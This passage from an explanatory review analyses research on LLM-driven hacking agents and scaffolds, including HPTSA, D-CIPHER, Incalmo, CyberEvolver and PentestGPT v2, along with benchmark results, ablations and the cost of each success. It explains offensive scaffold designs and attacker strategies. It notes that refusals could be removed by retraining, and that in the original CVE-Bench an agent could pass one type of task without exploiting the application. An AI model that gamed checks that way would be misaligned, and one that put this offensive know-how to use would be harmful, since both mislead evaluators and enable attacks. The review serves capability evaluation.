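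With GPT-4, HPTSA had a pass@5 of 42% and a pass@1 of 18%, respectively 2.0 and 4.3 times the scores of a single GPT-4 agent that also had no description. A single agent given the description had a pass@5 about 1.8 times the team's. Two conventional scanners, ZAP and Metasploit, exploited nothing.

Zhu and colleagues also tested HPTSA without its experts (using a general hacking agent for every job), without the documents, and without the hierarchy (calling experts at random). They report the results as ratios, which are easier to judge as counts. The figures below are reconstructions that fit the published percentages and ratios, assuming five attempts at each flaw:

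| Agent, all using GPT-4 | Flaws exploited (of 14) | Successful attempts (of 70) |
|---|---|---|
| HPTSA | 6 | 13 |
| HPTSA without documents | 5 | 6 |
| HPTSA without experts | 3 | 6 |
| HPTSA without hierarchy | 1 | 1 |
| Single agent | 3 | 3 |

The hierarchy seems to have mattered most, though the full gain required both the hierarchy and the experts. Experts called at random did worse than the single agent, presumably because most of them were looking for the wrong kind of flaw. A hierarchy without experts exploited no more flaws than the single agent, but it succeeded more often on the ones it could exploit.

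The direction of these results is more believable than their size, because all of the ratios depend on small counts. If the team had exploited one flaw fewer and the single agent one more, the advantage on pass@5 would have fallen from 2.0 times to 1.25. The 4.3-fold advantage on pass@1 depends on only three successes by the single agent, and the 13-fold loss from removing the hierarchy depends on one success.

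The pass@1 comparison also favours the team because each HPTSA attempt contains many smaller attempts, an advantage that has little to do with planning. In a run on a website-management system, the team manager called three experts three times each. The first expert logged in and stopped, then exploited a different flaw from the intended one, and found the right one on its third run. Later the manager narrowed another expert's instructions to the administrator's menus, and that expert succeeded on its first run. The manager passed on useful information, but the team also had nine chances to succeed in what counted as a single attempt. The 2.0-fold gain on pass@5 is a somewhat better guide, because the single agent had five tries. *Towards Optimal Agentic Architectures for Offensive Security Tasks* (2026) later compared teams and single agents under matched budgets.

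The team could not exploit some flaws, however often it tried. Better planning does not help much if an agent never finds the page it needs to attack. One flaw required a request to an address that appeared nowhere on the website, and another was on a page with no visible input box.

### The same team with weaker models

Zhu and colleagues also ran HPTSA with two open models, Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen 2.5 72B, and neither exploited any of the flaws. The scaffold that doubled GPT-4's score gave these models no uplift, which suggests that a model has to reach a certain level of ability before planners and experts can help it.

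Refusals complicate this reading because a model that refuses to carry out an attack may still be able to do it. The open models refused more often than GPT-4 did, and Llama's refusal rate was 31%. An attacker could try to remove the refusals by retraining the model.

Refusals probably don't explain everything, though. If 31% of Llama's attempts ended in refusal, about 48 of 70 would have remained, and at GPT-4's success rate those would have produced about nine successes rather than none. At the prices Zhu and colleagues quote, Qwen's average run of $1.41 paid for about 1.6 million tokens, more than three times as many as GPT-4 could have used for its $4.39. Qwen was evidently doing a lot of work without succeeding, which fits Zhu and colleagues' remark that the open models often repeated the same wrong approach. Llama's $0.30 bought only about 100,000 tokens, so many of its runs may have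 ended early, through refusal or for some other reason.

*CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) was a larger test, with 40 critical flaws in real web applications. When agents received a description of the flaw and five attempts, a team of agents exploited up to 13% of the flaws (about five), while the single agent from Cybench exploited 2.5% (one). The team also had sqlmap, a tool that automates SQL injection, and Zhu and colleagues attributed part of its success to its tools. *CyberEvolver* (2026) lists a much higher result from February 2026, 90% for OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex on 34 of the 40 tasks. It also notes that in the original version of CVE-Bench, an agent could pass one type of task by contacting a server directly, without exploiting the application.

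### What the planner added in D-CIPHER

Udeshi and colleagues tested D-CIPHER on NYU CTF Bench, a set of 200 tasks from university competitions, and reran an earlier single agent with the same models. Their tests are larger than HPTSA's and separate the planner's contribution more clearly. D-CIPHER also has an "auto-prompter", an agent that explores the task first and writes the planner's opening prompt.

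| Agent | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier single agent | 13.0% | 6.0% |
| D-CIPHER without planner | 14.0% | 9.0% |
| Full D-CIPHER | 19.0% | 10.5% |
| D-CIPHER without auto-prompter | 22.0% | 9.5% |

Without the planner, a single executor works from the auto-prompter's instructions. Adding the planner raised Claude's score by 5 points, or ten of the 200 tasks, but raised GPT-4o's by only 1.5 points, or three tasks, which could easily be luck. The auto-prompter seems to have hurt Claude on this test set, mainly on tasks that involve exploiting a compiled program, and to have helped slightly elsewhere.

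Claude gained 7.5 points over the earlier single agent on Cybench and 6 points on a set of 50 HackTheBox tasks. GPT-4o gained nothing on either. As with HPTSA, the model that was better at hacking gained more from the scaffold.

The HackTheBox results also show that a newer model can inflate a scaffold's apparent gain. Udeshi and colleagues compare D-CIPHER's 44% with the 26% that EnIGMA scored with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an 18-point lead. But they took EnIGMA's score from its original paper, which predates an update to Claude. With the updated Claude, the earlier single agent scored 38%.

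A strong planner couldn't make up for a weak executor. When Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model, replaced Sonnet as the executor, the score on NYU CTF Bench fell from 19% to 13%, no better than Sonnet working alone. Llama 3.1 405B solved just 3% of the tasks in D-CIPHER, mainly because it kept writing function calls in a format the scaffold couldn't run, not because it refused. This is stronger evidence than HPTSA's zeros that a scaffold needs a capable enough model.

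### MAPTA: three roles, but one agent on the benchmark

David and Gervais (2025), in *Multi-Agent Penetration Testing AI for the Web*, present MAPTA, a system with three agent roles. A coordinator plans the attack and can either run commands itself or delegate. Sandbox agents carry out sub-tasks in separate conversations on a shared virtual machine. A validation agent then tests each supposed flaw by running the attack from start to finish. Validation is useful on real software, where no flag confirms a success and models may report flaws that don't exist.

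MAPTA solved 80 of the 104 XBOW tasks (76.9%) with GPT-5. David and Gervais used only its coordinator on these tasks because they judged that the applications were simple enough for one agent and that the flag made validation unnecessary. The result is therefore for a single agent with a command line and Python, not a multi-agent system. It solved ten more tasks than the plain Codex agent that Dhakal and colleagues ran with GPT-5 did on its first pass.

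David and Gervais used the full team on ten open-source applications, with access to the source code, and found 19 flaws in six of them. The coordinator processed an average of 620,000 tokens per application, while the sandbox agents processed between 413,000 and 7.3 million. Delegation kept a lot of text out of the coordinator's context. But they report no single-agent run on the same applications and no ablation of the roles, so we can't tell how many of the flaws the team structure helped to find.

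### CTFAgent: improving a single agent instead

Agents also fail for reasons other than lost context. In *Measuring and Augmenting Large Language Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges*, Ji, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that models knew a great deal about security but often couldn't tell which piece of knowledge a task called for. GPT-4 Turbo got only about half of their open-ended questions right, and all the models they tested did far better on multiple-choice questions.

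The CTFAgent system keeps a single agent but gives it a database of lessons and a better working environment. The database holds nearly 2,000 lessons drawn from published solutions to past competitions. When the agent reads code, the scaffold looks up lessons about similar code, and when the agent proposes an attack, the scaffold looks up similar attacks. The working environment adds live connections to remote servers, a stronger decompiler and hints about common mistakes with tools.

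With GPT-4 Turbo, CTFAgent solved 73 of the 100 InterCode-CTF tasks, compared with 39 for the basic InterCode agent. It solved 61 without the improved environment and 59 without retrieval, so the two additions contributed about equally. Switching to o1-preview solved 11 of the 27 remaining tasks.

This ablation comes closer than EnIGMA's headline score to isolating the value of interactive tools, although the 12 tasks also include the effects of the hints and the new decompiler. Any overlap between the published solutions and the test tasks would inflate the retrieval gain. CTFAgent still did better than an earlier single agent in a newer contest, picoCTF 2024, where it solved 19 of 46 challenges and the earlier agent solved 12. On InterCode-CTF, CTFAgent solved 73 tasks without a planner or a team, about the same as EnIGMA's 72.

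### Incalmo: letting code do the executor's job

Incalmo takes over most of the executor's work from the model. Singer and colleagues designed it for attacks on whole networks using known flaws. The model plans by writing short Python functions that combine five high-level actions: scan a network, move to another machine, gain higher privileges, search a machine for information and copy data out. Ordinary code then translates each action into commands. To move to another machine, for example, this code looks up the target's known flaws and runs a matching exploit from a library.

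The scaffold also keeps a database of findings from the attack and can work out possible routes to a target. The model queries these services when it needs a fact, so its prompt doesn't have to contain the entire history.

Singer and colleagues built 40 simulated networks of 22 to 50 machines. An agent succeeded on a network if it obtained at least one key asset, meaning a machine or set of data, in any of five trials. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 37 of the 40 networks with Incalmo, and on 3 with a command line and a prompt written with an expert's help. This is by far the largest same-model gain among these systems, but the bar for success was low, and Incalmo obtained every key asset on only 9 networks.

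Ablations on ten of the networks suggest that most of the gain came from the high-level actions. Singer and colleagues replaced them with 19 lower-level ones, such as reading a file or running a particular exploit, and kept the database and route-finder. None of the ten models they tried succeeded on any network. When they instead kept the high-level actions but removed the model's access to the database and route-finder, each model succeeded on one to five fewer networks.

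Another experiment suggests that dividing the work was not enough by itself. Singer and colleagues replaced the code behind all five of Incalmo's actions with executors that ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was also the planner. This version was much closer to HPTSA or D-CIPHER, and it failed on all three test networks. When they replaced only one action at a time, some versions still succeeded on all three. The limit of ten interactions per sub-task may have held the model-run executors back, but reliable code seems to have been essential.

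Because the code did so much, the choice of model mattered less. Each of the ten models, including small ones such as Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, succeeded on six to nine of the ten networks. In HPTSA, by contrast, the model had to find each flaw and write the attack itself, and the weaker models scored zero. A model therefore needs less capability when its scaffold does more of the hacking.

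Ready-made attack code doesn't guarantee success either. Singer and colleagues also tested Caldera, a conventional attack tool with more than 1,000 built-in actions and no language model. It made almost no progress on the ten networks and often attacked its own machine. However, Caldera's actions differ from Incalmo's, so the comparison can't show how much the model's planning contributed.

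## 2025: more attempts, larger budgets and agents that improve themselves

A team of agents usually does more work per attempt than a single agent. In HPTSA, one attempt could include nine runs by different experts. Some of the uplift from planners and teams may therefore come from extra computation, which an attacker can buy without designing anything. Several studies from 2025 onwards measured how much extra computation helps by itself, and whether an agent can use it to improve its own scaffold.

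### What eight GPU-hours bought

Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, imagined an attacker with an open model, a basic agent and a little computing power. The attacker has no stronger model to ask and no outside knowledge, but can tell whether an attack worked. The researchers, most of them at Princeton University, allowed this attacker five kinds of change:

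- run the agent again from the start (repeated sampling)
- allow more turns in each attempt
- have the model revise the task prompt after each failure, noting what to stop doing and what to try
- have the model redesign the agent's workflow, meaning the control code that turns a task into actions
- train the model on records of its own successful runs

The first two of these let the agent run for longer without changing its design. Prompt revision and workflow redesign change the scaffold. Only the last changes the model's weights, the numbers set during training.

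Wei and colleagues used Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model with 32 billion parameters, in a single agent with 20 turns. They tested it on 36 InterCode-CTF tasks and kept another 54 for practice. The unmodified agent solved 58% of the test tasks, or about 21, in one attempt each. The budget was equivalent to eight hours on one Nvidia H100 chip, which cost less than $36.

Within that budget, the best method improved performance by more than 40%. That is a relative gain: the success rate rose from 58% to at least 81%, or by about 23 percentage points. Their counts of unsolved tasks help to show where gains came from:

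| Change | What it alters | Unsolved before (of 36) | Unsolved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten attempts instead of one | Number of attempts | 15.1 | 7.0 |
| Ten attempts, revising the prompt after each failure | Prompt | 16.2 | 6.7 |
| 30 turns instead of 20 | Turn limit | 16.2 | 15.1 |
| Two rounds of workflow redesign | Control code | 16.2 | 13.2 |
| Five training passes over 33 successful runs | Model weights | 16.2 | 16.8 |

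These are averages over several runs, and 15.1 and 16.2 are two estimates for the same unmodified agent.

Ten plain attempts raised the success rate from 58% to 81%, a relative gain of 39%. Repeated attempts therefore achieved nearly all of the headline improvement without any change to the agent. Eight GPU-hours would have been enough for 33 such attempts.

Wei and colleagues considered prompt revision the most dangerous of the five changes because it searched more efficiently than plain retries. But it led by only 0.9 tasks after five attempts and 0.3 after ten, less than the 1.1-task difference between the two estimates for the unmodified agent. Revision also uses more of the budget per round, and the same budget covered at most 15 rounds.

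Extra turns did much less, especially on harder tests. On the 200 tasks of NYU CTF Bench, tripling the limit from 10 turns to 30 reduced the average number of unsolved tasks from 194.9 to 193.2. Far fewer runs ended at the turn limit (73 instead of 131), but more failed for other reasons. Runs that ended in badly formatted output rose from 14 to 61, and runs that overflowed the model's context window, the amount of text it can read at once, rose from 13 to 32. In one InterCode-CTF run with a limit of 60 turns, the agent repeated the same reply from turn 5 until the end.

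### When the attacker gets only one attempt

Wei and colleagues call a target, such as a private copy of a program, "non-stateful" if the attacker can reset it after a failure. A login page that locks accounts is "stateful", so the attacker has to prepare on something else first.

In this second situation, design mattered more. After two rounds of workflow redesign, which used roughly 5.5 GPU-hours, the agent solved three more tasks when given one attempt at each, raising the success rate by about 8 percentage points. Allowing more than 40 turns did not help further. The redesign eliminated badly formatted output, which had caused about three failures per run. Turtayev and colleagues had got a similar benefit from structured output by reading the logs themselves, whereas here the model used computation to find the improvement. The search was noisy, though, and nine rounds did no better than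 two.

The evidence on training is contradictory. Wei and colleagues report that training for five passes over the successful runs improved the model on the test tasks at every number of attempts. But their failure counts show slightly more unsolved tasks after training, and after ten passes the agent got stuck repeating itself twice as often. Training also took 7.1 GPU-hours, most of the budget. The training set was very small, so the result doesn't show that changing the weights is ineffective in general. *Cyber-Zero* (2025) trained small Qwen3 models on synthetic records of hacking runs. Both the original and the trained models scored higher as the number of attempts rose from one to five, so training and retrying can evidently be combined.

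### Agents that rewrite their own scaffolds

*CyberEvolver*, a more ambitious system from 2026, makes a stronger case for redesigning the scaffold. It starts with a minimal agent, which the model changes after each failure on a given target. The model condenses the record of the failed run and diagnoses what went wrong. It then edits up to four parts of the scaffold: the general strategy, the rules for using the command line, the code that filters tool outputs and a library of skills. The system produces several variants, runs them and builds on the most promising ones, with at most 16 runs per target.

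Across four open models and four sets of tasks, the self-modifying agent's solve rate was on average 13.6 percentage points higher than the original agent's with 16 attempts, and it used 17.5% fewer tokens. More retries barely helped the original agent by then, with the increase from four attempts to 16 adding only 1.4 points.

This gain could have come simply from remembering earlier failures, since plain retries begin with an empty record each time. A further experiment helps to separate the two explanations. The researchers gave a rival method, ACE, 16 rounds on each target, during which it could improve a written playbook but not the agent's code. These are the results with Kimi K2.5:

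| Test set | 16 plain attempts | 16 rounds with a playbook | Up to 16 self-modified agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| NYU CTF Bench | 39.6% | 43.2% | 54.7% |
| AutoPenBench (penetration testing) | 60.6% | 54.5% | 72.7% |
| CVE-Bench, without flaw descriptions | 20.0% | 27.5% | 37.5% |

The playbook added less than 2 points on average over plain attempts, while self-modification added about 15. Memory of past failures therefore seems to explain only a small part of the gain, at least in the form ACE used. The advantage did not consistently shrink for better models. Kimi, which had the highest scores, gained 13 points across the four sets, close to the average.

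The 13.6-point gain comes from a system that builds a new scaffold for each target, using feedback from that target, so it doesn't show how much a better fixed design would add. Like plain retries, this approach works only if repeated failures are allowed. The comparison with human-designed agents was also uneven, because those agents had four attempts per task and the system had 16 runs. The test covered only open models, so it doesn't show whether the strongest closed models would gain as much.

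### Budgets of 50 million tokens

The other way to use a larger budget is to let a single attempt run for much longer. Evaluators had seen little reason to do this because earlier models lost track of their work, failed to recover from mistakes and stopped making progress. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, found that this had changed in models released around November 2025. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, recent models could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual.

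Each organisation ran older and newer models on a selection of its own private tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, so an evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have recorded them as beyond the model's ability.

The success rates AISI measured rose by roughly the same number of percentage points with each doubling of the token budget. In its illustration, a model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million, which is a gain of about 5.4 points per doubling over about 4.6 doublings. Each doubling requires twice as many additional tokens as the one before, so the first takes 2 million more and the last takes 25 million more for the same gain.

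These costs are still small for an attacker. With the 50-million-token limit, AISI's average run cost about $10 and the most expensive less than $60. Irregular's runs averaged from under $1 on easy challenges to nearly $100 on a few of the hardest. Evaluators pay more because they need many runs. Ten attempts at each of 100 tasks would cost $10,000 at AISI's average.

A model can't use 50 million tokens without help from its scaffold, because the history would overflow its context window. AISI therefore used compaction, which shortens the history, and Irregular did something similar. Compaction let every model continue. Within the same type of scaffold, larger budgets improved the older models substantially, but the newer ones gained more.

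This is an interaction between model and scaffold, because without compaction a newer model might have filled its context window before its advantage appeared. AISI concluded that the ability to exploit a long run depends on the model, but warned that "we cannot precisely quantify the relative contributions of scaffold design and model capability". Separating them would require, at a minimum, running both generations with and without compaction. Even then they would be hard to separate, because compaction often relies on the model to summarise its own history, and a better model may write better summaries and so make the same scaffold work better.

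AISI's later tests support the same conclusion. For its main measure of progress, AISI kept a limit of 2.5 million tokens and a simple scaffold so that results would be comparable over time. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* acknowledges that both choices understate what models can do. On simulated attacks against company networks, AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens and expected even larger budgets to help, especially for recent models.

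A better model can also make a large token budget unnecessary. AISI's main test set has six tasks that take human experts an estimated eight hours or more. Claude Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt within a limit of 2.5 million tokens. GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt within that limit, and solved the sixth every time once AISI removed it.

### Changing prompts, tools and limits one at a time

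Larger budgets don't help every model. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes tests by government AI institutes from several countries. For the cybersecurity part, the UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two unnamed open models, E and F, on Cybench and 79 InterCode-CTF tasks. Each model had a command line, Python, 2.5 million tokens and ten attempts per task. The institutes then varied one setting at a time.

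Both models reached diminishing returns before 1 million tokens. Model E hit the token limit in about 81% of its failures on Cybench, but doubling the limit to 5 million barely changed its score, which shows why hitting a limit is poor evidence that a higher one would help. Seah and colleagues suggest that the model was using its tokens unproductively. AISI's models had gained from much larger budgets, but the two studies used different tasks and scaffolds, so the difference in results may not be due to the models alone.

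Changes to the prompt had no significant effect either. Asking for explicit step-by-step reasoning lowered Model E's average on InterCode-CTF from 67.5% to about 62%, and Model F's scores also fell slightly. Turtayev and colleagues had seen much larger gains from ReAct prompts with GPT-4o, but they started from a far more restrictive setup, while these institutes were adjusting an agent that already had the basics.

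Removing a tool also had no significant effect on success rates, mainly because the models worked around the loss. When the institutes removed the dedicated Python tool, Python was still installed on the machine, so the agents ran it from the command line. When the institutes removed the command-line tool, the agents ran commands from inside Python programs. The removals therefore mostly took away a convenient interface rather than an ability.

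Working around the missing Python tool, however, raised token use on InterCode-CTF about 13-fold for Model E and 120-fold for Model F. Success rates hardly changed without the tool, so comparing them alone would have missed this added cost.

The exercise also confirmed that retries can hide a lot of inconsistency. Model F solved 45 of the 79 InterCode-CTF tasks on some attempts but not others, and Model E did so on 39, so the result of a single run depended partly on luck for about half of the tasks. That is a reason to compare any elaborate scaffold with several independent runs of a simple one, as researchers did in April 2026 with the best of three independent agents.

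### Cost per success

If success keeps rising with spending, a single success rate describes only one point on a curve. Evaluators often report the score at which the curve levels off, but METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures AI abilities, points out that this score isn't well defined if the curve never does. One alternative is to fix a target score and report what it costs to reach it. For a single task, Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* proposes a simpler measure, the expected cost per success:

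cost per success = total cost of all runs ÷ number of successful runs

The expected cost of a success equals the average cost of a run divided by the success rate. In one of Irregular's challenges, the agent had to exploit a program that used cryptography incorrectly. A leading model succeeded in only 1.7% of runs, but the average run cost $3.81. The expected cost of a success was therefore $3.81 ÷ 0.017, or about $224, which many criminals could afford.

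The $224 is an average, so an attacker could pay much more or less. If every attempt has the same independent chance of succeeding, $224 pays for about 59 attempts, which give a 64% chance of at least one success. A 95% chance would take about 175 attempts and $670.

The cost of solving this challenge has to include failed runs, because counting only a successful run would make it look almost 80 times cheaper than it was. A successful run cost only $2.87 because it stopped at the goal, whereas failed runs often continued to the limit. Seah and colleagues also found that failed runs were longer, averaging 133 messages compared with 28 for successful ones.

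Estimates based on rare successes are also unreliable. In another challenge, which involved moving between machines and exploiting a known flaw, the model succeeded in 4.16% of runs at an average of $40.18 per run, or $965 per success. That rate would match one success in 24 runs. If so, a second success in those runs would have halved the cost per success.

Cost per success can help to set a budget. With a very small budget, nearly every run fails, so each success is expensive. If the budget is very large, much of the money is spent on runs that went wrong much earlier. AISI and Irregular found both effects on their difficult challenges, and the cost per success was lowest at a budget between these extremes.

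Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026), in *Beyond Success Rate*, provide an example of the expensive end. They ran DeepSeek V4 Flash on 39 Cybench tasks in a simple agent with compaction. Raising the spending limit from $0.80 to $2.10 per attempt increased the success rate from 76.1% to 86.4% and the cost per solved task from $1.03 to $1.45. That modest rise in the average conceals a steep rise at the margin, where each additional solved task cost about four and a half times as much as the earlier average. (Both dollar figures seem to set the cost of three passes against the number of tasks solved in one, so the true costs are probably about a third as high. The ratio is unaffected.)

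Switching models was more cost-effective. With the same agent, GPT-5.5 solved 94.1% of the tasks for $1.16 each, and most of its successes cost less than the lower spending limit. It averaged 21 tool calls per attempt, compared with 145 for DeepSeek.

When comparing scaffolds, cost per success can capture savings that a success rate misses, such as the tokens saved by the joint exercise's Python tool. But it leaves out what the attacker spent on building the scaffold, and an attacker who can't reproduce the evaluators' scaffold may pay far more for each success. Prices also change, so Irregular suggests reporting token counts alongside dollars. Irregular considers cost per success most useful for attackers who can try many targets and don't mind failing. A spy trying to enter one well-guarded network may get very few attempts before the defenders notice, so being able to afford more attempts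 would help little.

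## Late 2025 to early 2026: newer models narrow the gap between agent designs

Hacking agents improved quickly in the second half of 2025. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* gives results on private tasks that experts wrote to avoid overlap with public challenges. The hard tasks involve chaining several flaws, working out an undocumented network protocol or breaking unfamiliar cryptography. The leading models averaged close to zero on these until mid-2025 and about 60% by late autumn.

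Irregular attributes the improvement to better reasoning, training data, scaffolds and tools. Its results can't show how much each contributed, because the successive averages come from different models in different scaffolds.

The same problem affects the rise on Cybench from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025. The 10% matches the score of Claude 3 Opus in tests by Zhang and colleagues, who limited its input to 6,000 tokens at a time. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 82% when Anthropic tested it with a code editor, several terminal sessions at once and a machine stocked with standard hacking tools. Both figures are success rates for a single attempt, so retries don't explain the rise, but the model and the scaffold both changed.

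Anthropic's own comparisons suggest that better models caused much of the improvement. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 60% in the company's tests, and Opus 4.5 scored 82% about two months later, apparently in the same environment. Anthropic's *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025) reports that, with ten attempts at each of 37 tasks, the success rate rose from 35.9% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, to 76.5% for Sonnet 4.5. Test conditions matter too, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored only 17.5% on Princeton's *Cybench Leaderboard*.

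In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview solved all 35 Cybench tasks that Anthropic ran, on each of ten attempts. Anthropic concluded that the benchmark was no longer informative about the best models.

We can't tell from these figures whether the choice of scaffold came to matter less as models improved, because that requires running the same scaffolds with older and newer models.

### Five systems with old and new models

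Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?*, ran such a comparison with five systems. One was PentestGPT, which Gelei Deng and others had introduced in 2023. The others were AutoPT, a single agent that moves through fixed phases; PentestAgent, a team that looks up documents about tools and attacks; VulnBot, a team that splits an attack into three phases; and Cochise, the Active Directory specialist from *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?*

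Deng and colleagues tested each system with four models on the XBOW benchmark, the 13 practice machines from the 2023 PentestGPT study, and GOAD. They reported the best of three trials. These are the XBOW scores:

| System | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gain from GPT-4o to GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PentestGPT | 27% | 42% | 36% | 39% | +15 points |
| AutoPT | 28% | 40% | 35% | 37% | +12 points |
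| PentestAgent | 34% | 49% | 42% | 46% | +15 points |
| VulnBot | 39% | 45% | 44% | 46% | +6 points |
| Cochise | 34% | 43% | 39% | 39% | +9 points |
| Gap between best and worst | 12 points | 9 points | 9 points | 9 points | |

According to Deng and colleagues, the gaps between systems shrank by over half when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o. They measured the gap relative to the weakest system:

- **GPT-4o:** (39 − 27) ÷ 27 = 44%
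- **GPT-5:** (49 − 40) ÷ 40 = 22.5%

The relative gap fell by slightly less than half, mostly because the worst system's score, which is the denominator, was higher with GPT-5. The gap in percentage points fell by only a quarter, from 12 to 9. Had it stayed at 12, the relative gap would still have dropped to 30%. The best system failed on 16% fewer tasks than the worst with GPT-4o and 15% fewer with GPT-5, so the relative gap in failures hardly changed.

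Even the three-point narrowing depends on VulnBot, which had the highest score with GPT-4o and gained the least from GPT-5. Without VulnBot, the gap would have widened from 7 points to 9. In later tests by the same researchers, XBOW scores varied by 2 to 3 points between trials, so chance could account for much of the change.

The other two benchmarks don't show a clear convergence either. On the 13 practice machines, Deng and colleagues give a range of 4 to 6 machines with GPT-4o and 7 to 8 with GPT-5. The GPT-5 range leaves out Cochise, which stayed at 4. With Cochise included, the gap between the best and worst systems grew from two machines with GPT-4o to four with GPT-5. On GOAD, Cochise compromised one more machine than any other system did with either model.

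Deng and colleagues later ran four of the systems, without Cochise, on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, each with extended reasoning off and then on. The gap on XBOW was between 8 and 11 points in all six settings, so it did not keep shrinking as the models improved. The order was also the same every time, with PentestAgent first, followed by VulnBot, PentestGPT and AutoPT. This is unlikely to be luck, so some of the differences between designs were evidently real and persisted across models.

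Replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 added 11.4 points on average, about as much as the gap between the best and worst designs. The weakest system with GPT-5 scored slightly higher than the strongest with GPT-4o. An attacker with a poor scaffold could therefore catch up with the best GPT-4o system just by switching to GPT-5.

### Missing tools and poor planning

Deng and colleagues examined 200 unsuccessful runs, 40 from each system, to find out why the agents failed. Two researchers classified the runs separately and then settled their disagreements. They found two broad kinds of failure.

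In a Type A failure, the agent has the right idea but lacks the tool or knowledge to carry it out. It may find a flaw in a website's database but then write a malformed command. In a Type B failure, the agent has the tools and knowledge it needs, as its earlier successful commands show, but plans badly or loses track of what it has found.

| Cause of failure | Type | Share of the 200 runs |
|---|---|---|
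| Missing tool or wrong command syntax | A | 26% |
| Misread output or missing knowledge | A | 16% |
| Forgetting earlier findings | B | 18% |
| Committing too early to one line of attack | B | 16% |
| Poor balance between exploring and attacking | B | 12% |
| Failing to connect the steps of an attack | B | 12% |

Overall, 42% of failures were Type A and 58% were Type B, but this split depends on the mix of tests. XBOW tasks usually take one to three steps, and 68% of the failures there were Type A. On GOAD, where an attack takes five to ten steps across several machines, 79% of failures were Type B.

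If Type A failures come from missing tools and knowledge, supplying these should fix them. Deng and colleagues gave PentestGPT the tool documentation it lacked, and its XBOW score rose from 27% to 38%. The starting score matches the one for GPT-4o, so documentation alone seems to have brought the weakest system within a point of the strongest. (Switching to GPT-5 without the documentation added even more, 15 points.)

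But PentestGPT had been failing on 73% of the tasks, and the documentation fixed only about 15% of those failures, far fewer than the 68% classified as Type A. Some of the rest may have needed new tools rather than instructions, and an agent that gets past one obstacle may run into another. The experiment shows that better documentation fixes some failures, but it doesn't show that engineering can eliminate Type A failures.

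Deng and colleagues say Type B failures all occur because agents can't judge how difficult a line of attack is while pursuing it. An agent that can't tell whether success is 3 steps away or 30 doesn't know when to give up. They report that adding a difficulty assessment cut the Type B failure rate from 58% to 27% and left the Type A rate unchanged.

Those figures can't both be shares of the remaining failures, because the two types together make up all of them. The 27% is probably a share of the original failures. If so, about 31 of every 100 runs that originally failed would now succeed. The paper reports this result only in its introduction and doesn't say which agents or how many runs it covers, so it is weak evidence for the diagnosis. The paper's tests of its new agent are more informative.

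### PentestGPT v2

PentestGPT v2 is a single agent with three main additions to a simple loop:

- **A tool layer** gives the model standard interfaces to 38 security tools, checks its inputs and retrieves relevant documentation. Deng and colleagues kept published solutions to the test machines out of the documentation.
- **A planner** keeps a tree of possible attacks and scores the difficulty of each branch. The score combines the estimated number of steps left, the strength of the evidence, the share of the context window already used and the success rate on that branch so far. The agent attacks when a branch looks easy, gathers more information when it looks hard, and drops it if it still looks hopeless after several attempts.
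- **A memory** stores machines, passwords and flaws in a database, and gives the model only the entries relevant to the current branch.

The planner relies on the model to estimate how many steps are left. In a pilot study with GPT-4o, these estimates were off by 4.2 steps on average, a large error for attacks that take five to ten steps. They ranked branches from nearest to farthest more accurately (a rank correlation of 0.71), so the planner uses only the relative estimates.

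On the 13 practice machines, PentestGPT v2 explored an average of 7.8 branches, compared with 3.2 for the original PentestGPT, and it switched branches after about 5 steps instead of 12. On one machine, Falafel, both agents extracted scrambled passwords from a database. The original made 47 failed attempts to crack them and never returned to other possibilities. PentestGPT v2 looked for another way to log in, retrieved documentation on that type of scrambled password, and found that the website compared such passwords incorrectly. It needed both the planner and the documentation to get in.

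Deng and colleagues also tested the additions one after another, starting from a plain agent with a command line. This table puts those results beside the older systems' scores, all with GPT-5.2 and extended reasoning:

| Agent | XBOW | Practice machines (of 13) | GOAD machines (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | 54% | 8 | 2 |
| AutoPT | 50% | 7 | 1 |
| PentestGPT | 53% | 8 | 1 |
| VulnBot | 56% | 9 | 2 |
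| PentestAgent | 61% | 9 | 2 |
| Plain agent + tool layer | 68% | 9 | 2 |
| Plain agent + tool layer + planner | 77% | 11 | 3 |
| Full PentestGPT v2 | 85% | 12 | 4 |

With a late-2025 model, the older specialised scaffolds added very little to the plain agent's performance (top half of the table). On XBOW, they scored between 4 points below and 7 points above it. None beat it by more than one practice machine, and none beat it on GOAD. There was no plain agent with GPT-4o for comparison, so we can't tell whether the scaffolds' uplift had shrunk or had always been small.

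PentestGPT v2, by contrast, scored 31 points higher than the plain agent on XBOW and compromised twice as many GOAD machines. A specialised scaffold could evidently still add a lot to a strong model. But the plain agent was a weak baseline. In tests by Dhakal and colleagues, Codex had solved 67% of the XBOW tasks with the older GPT-5. They also compared PentestGPT v2 with an ordinary coding agent.

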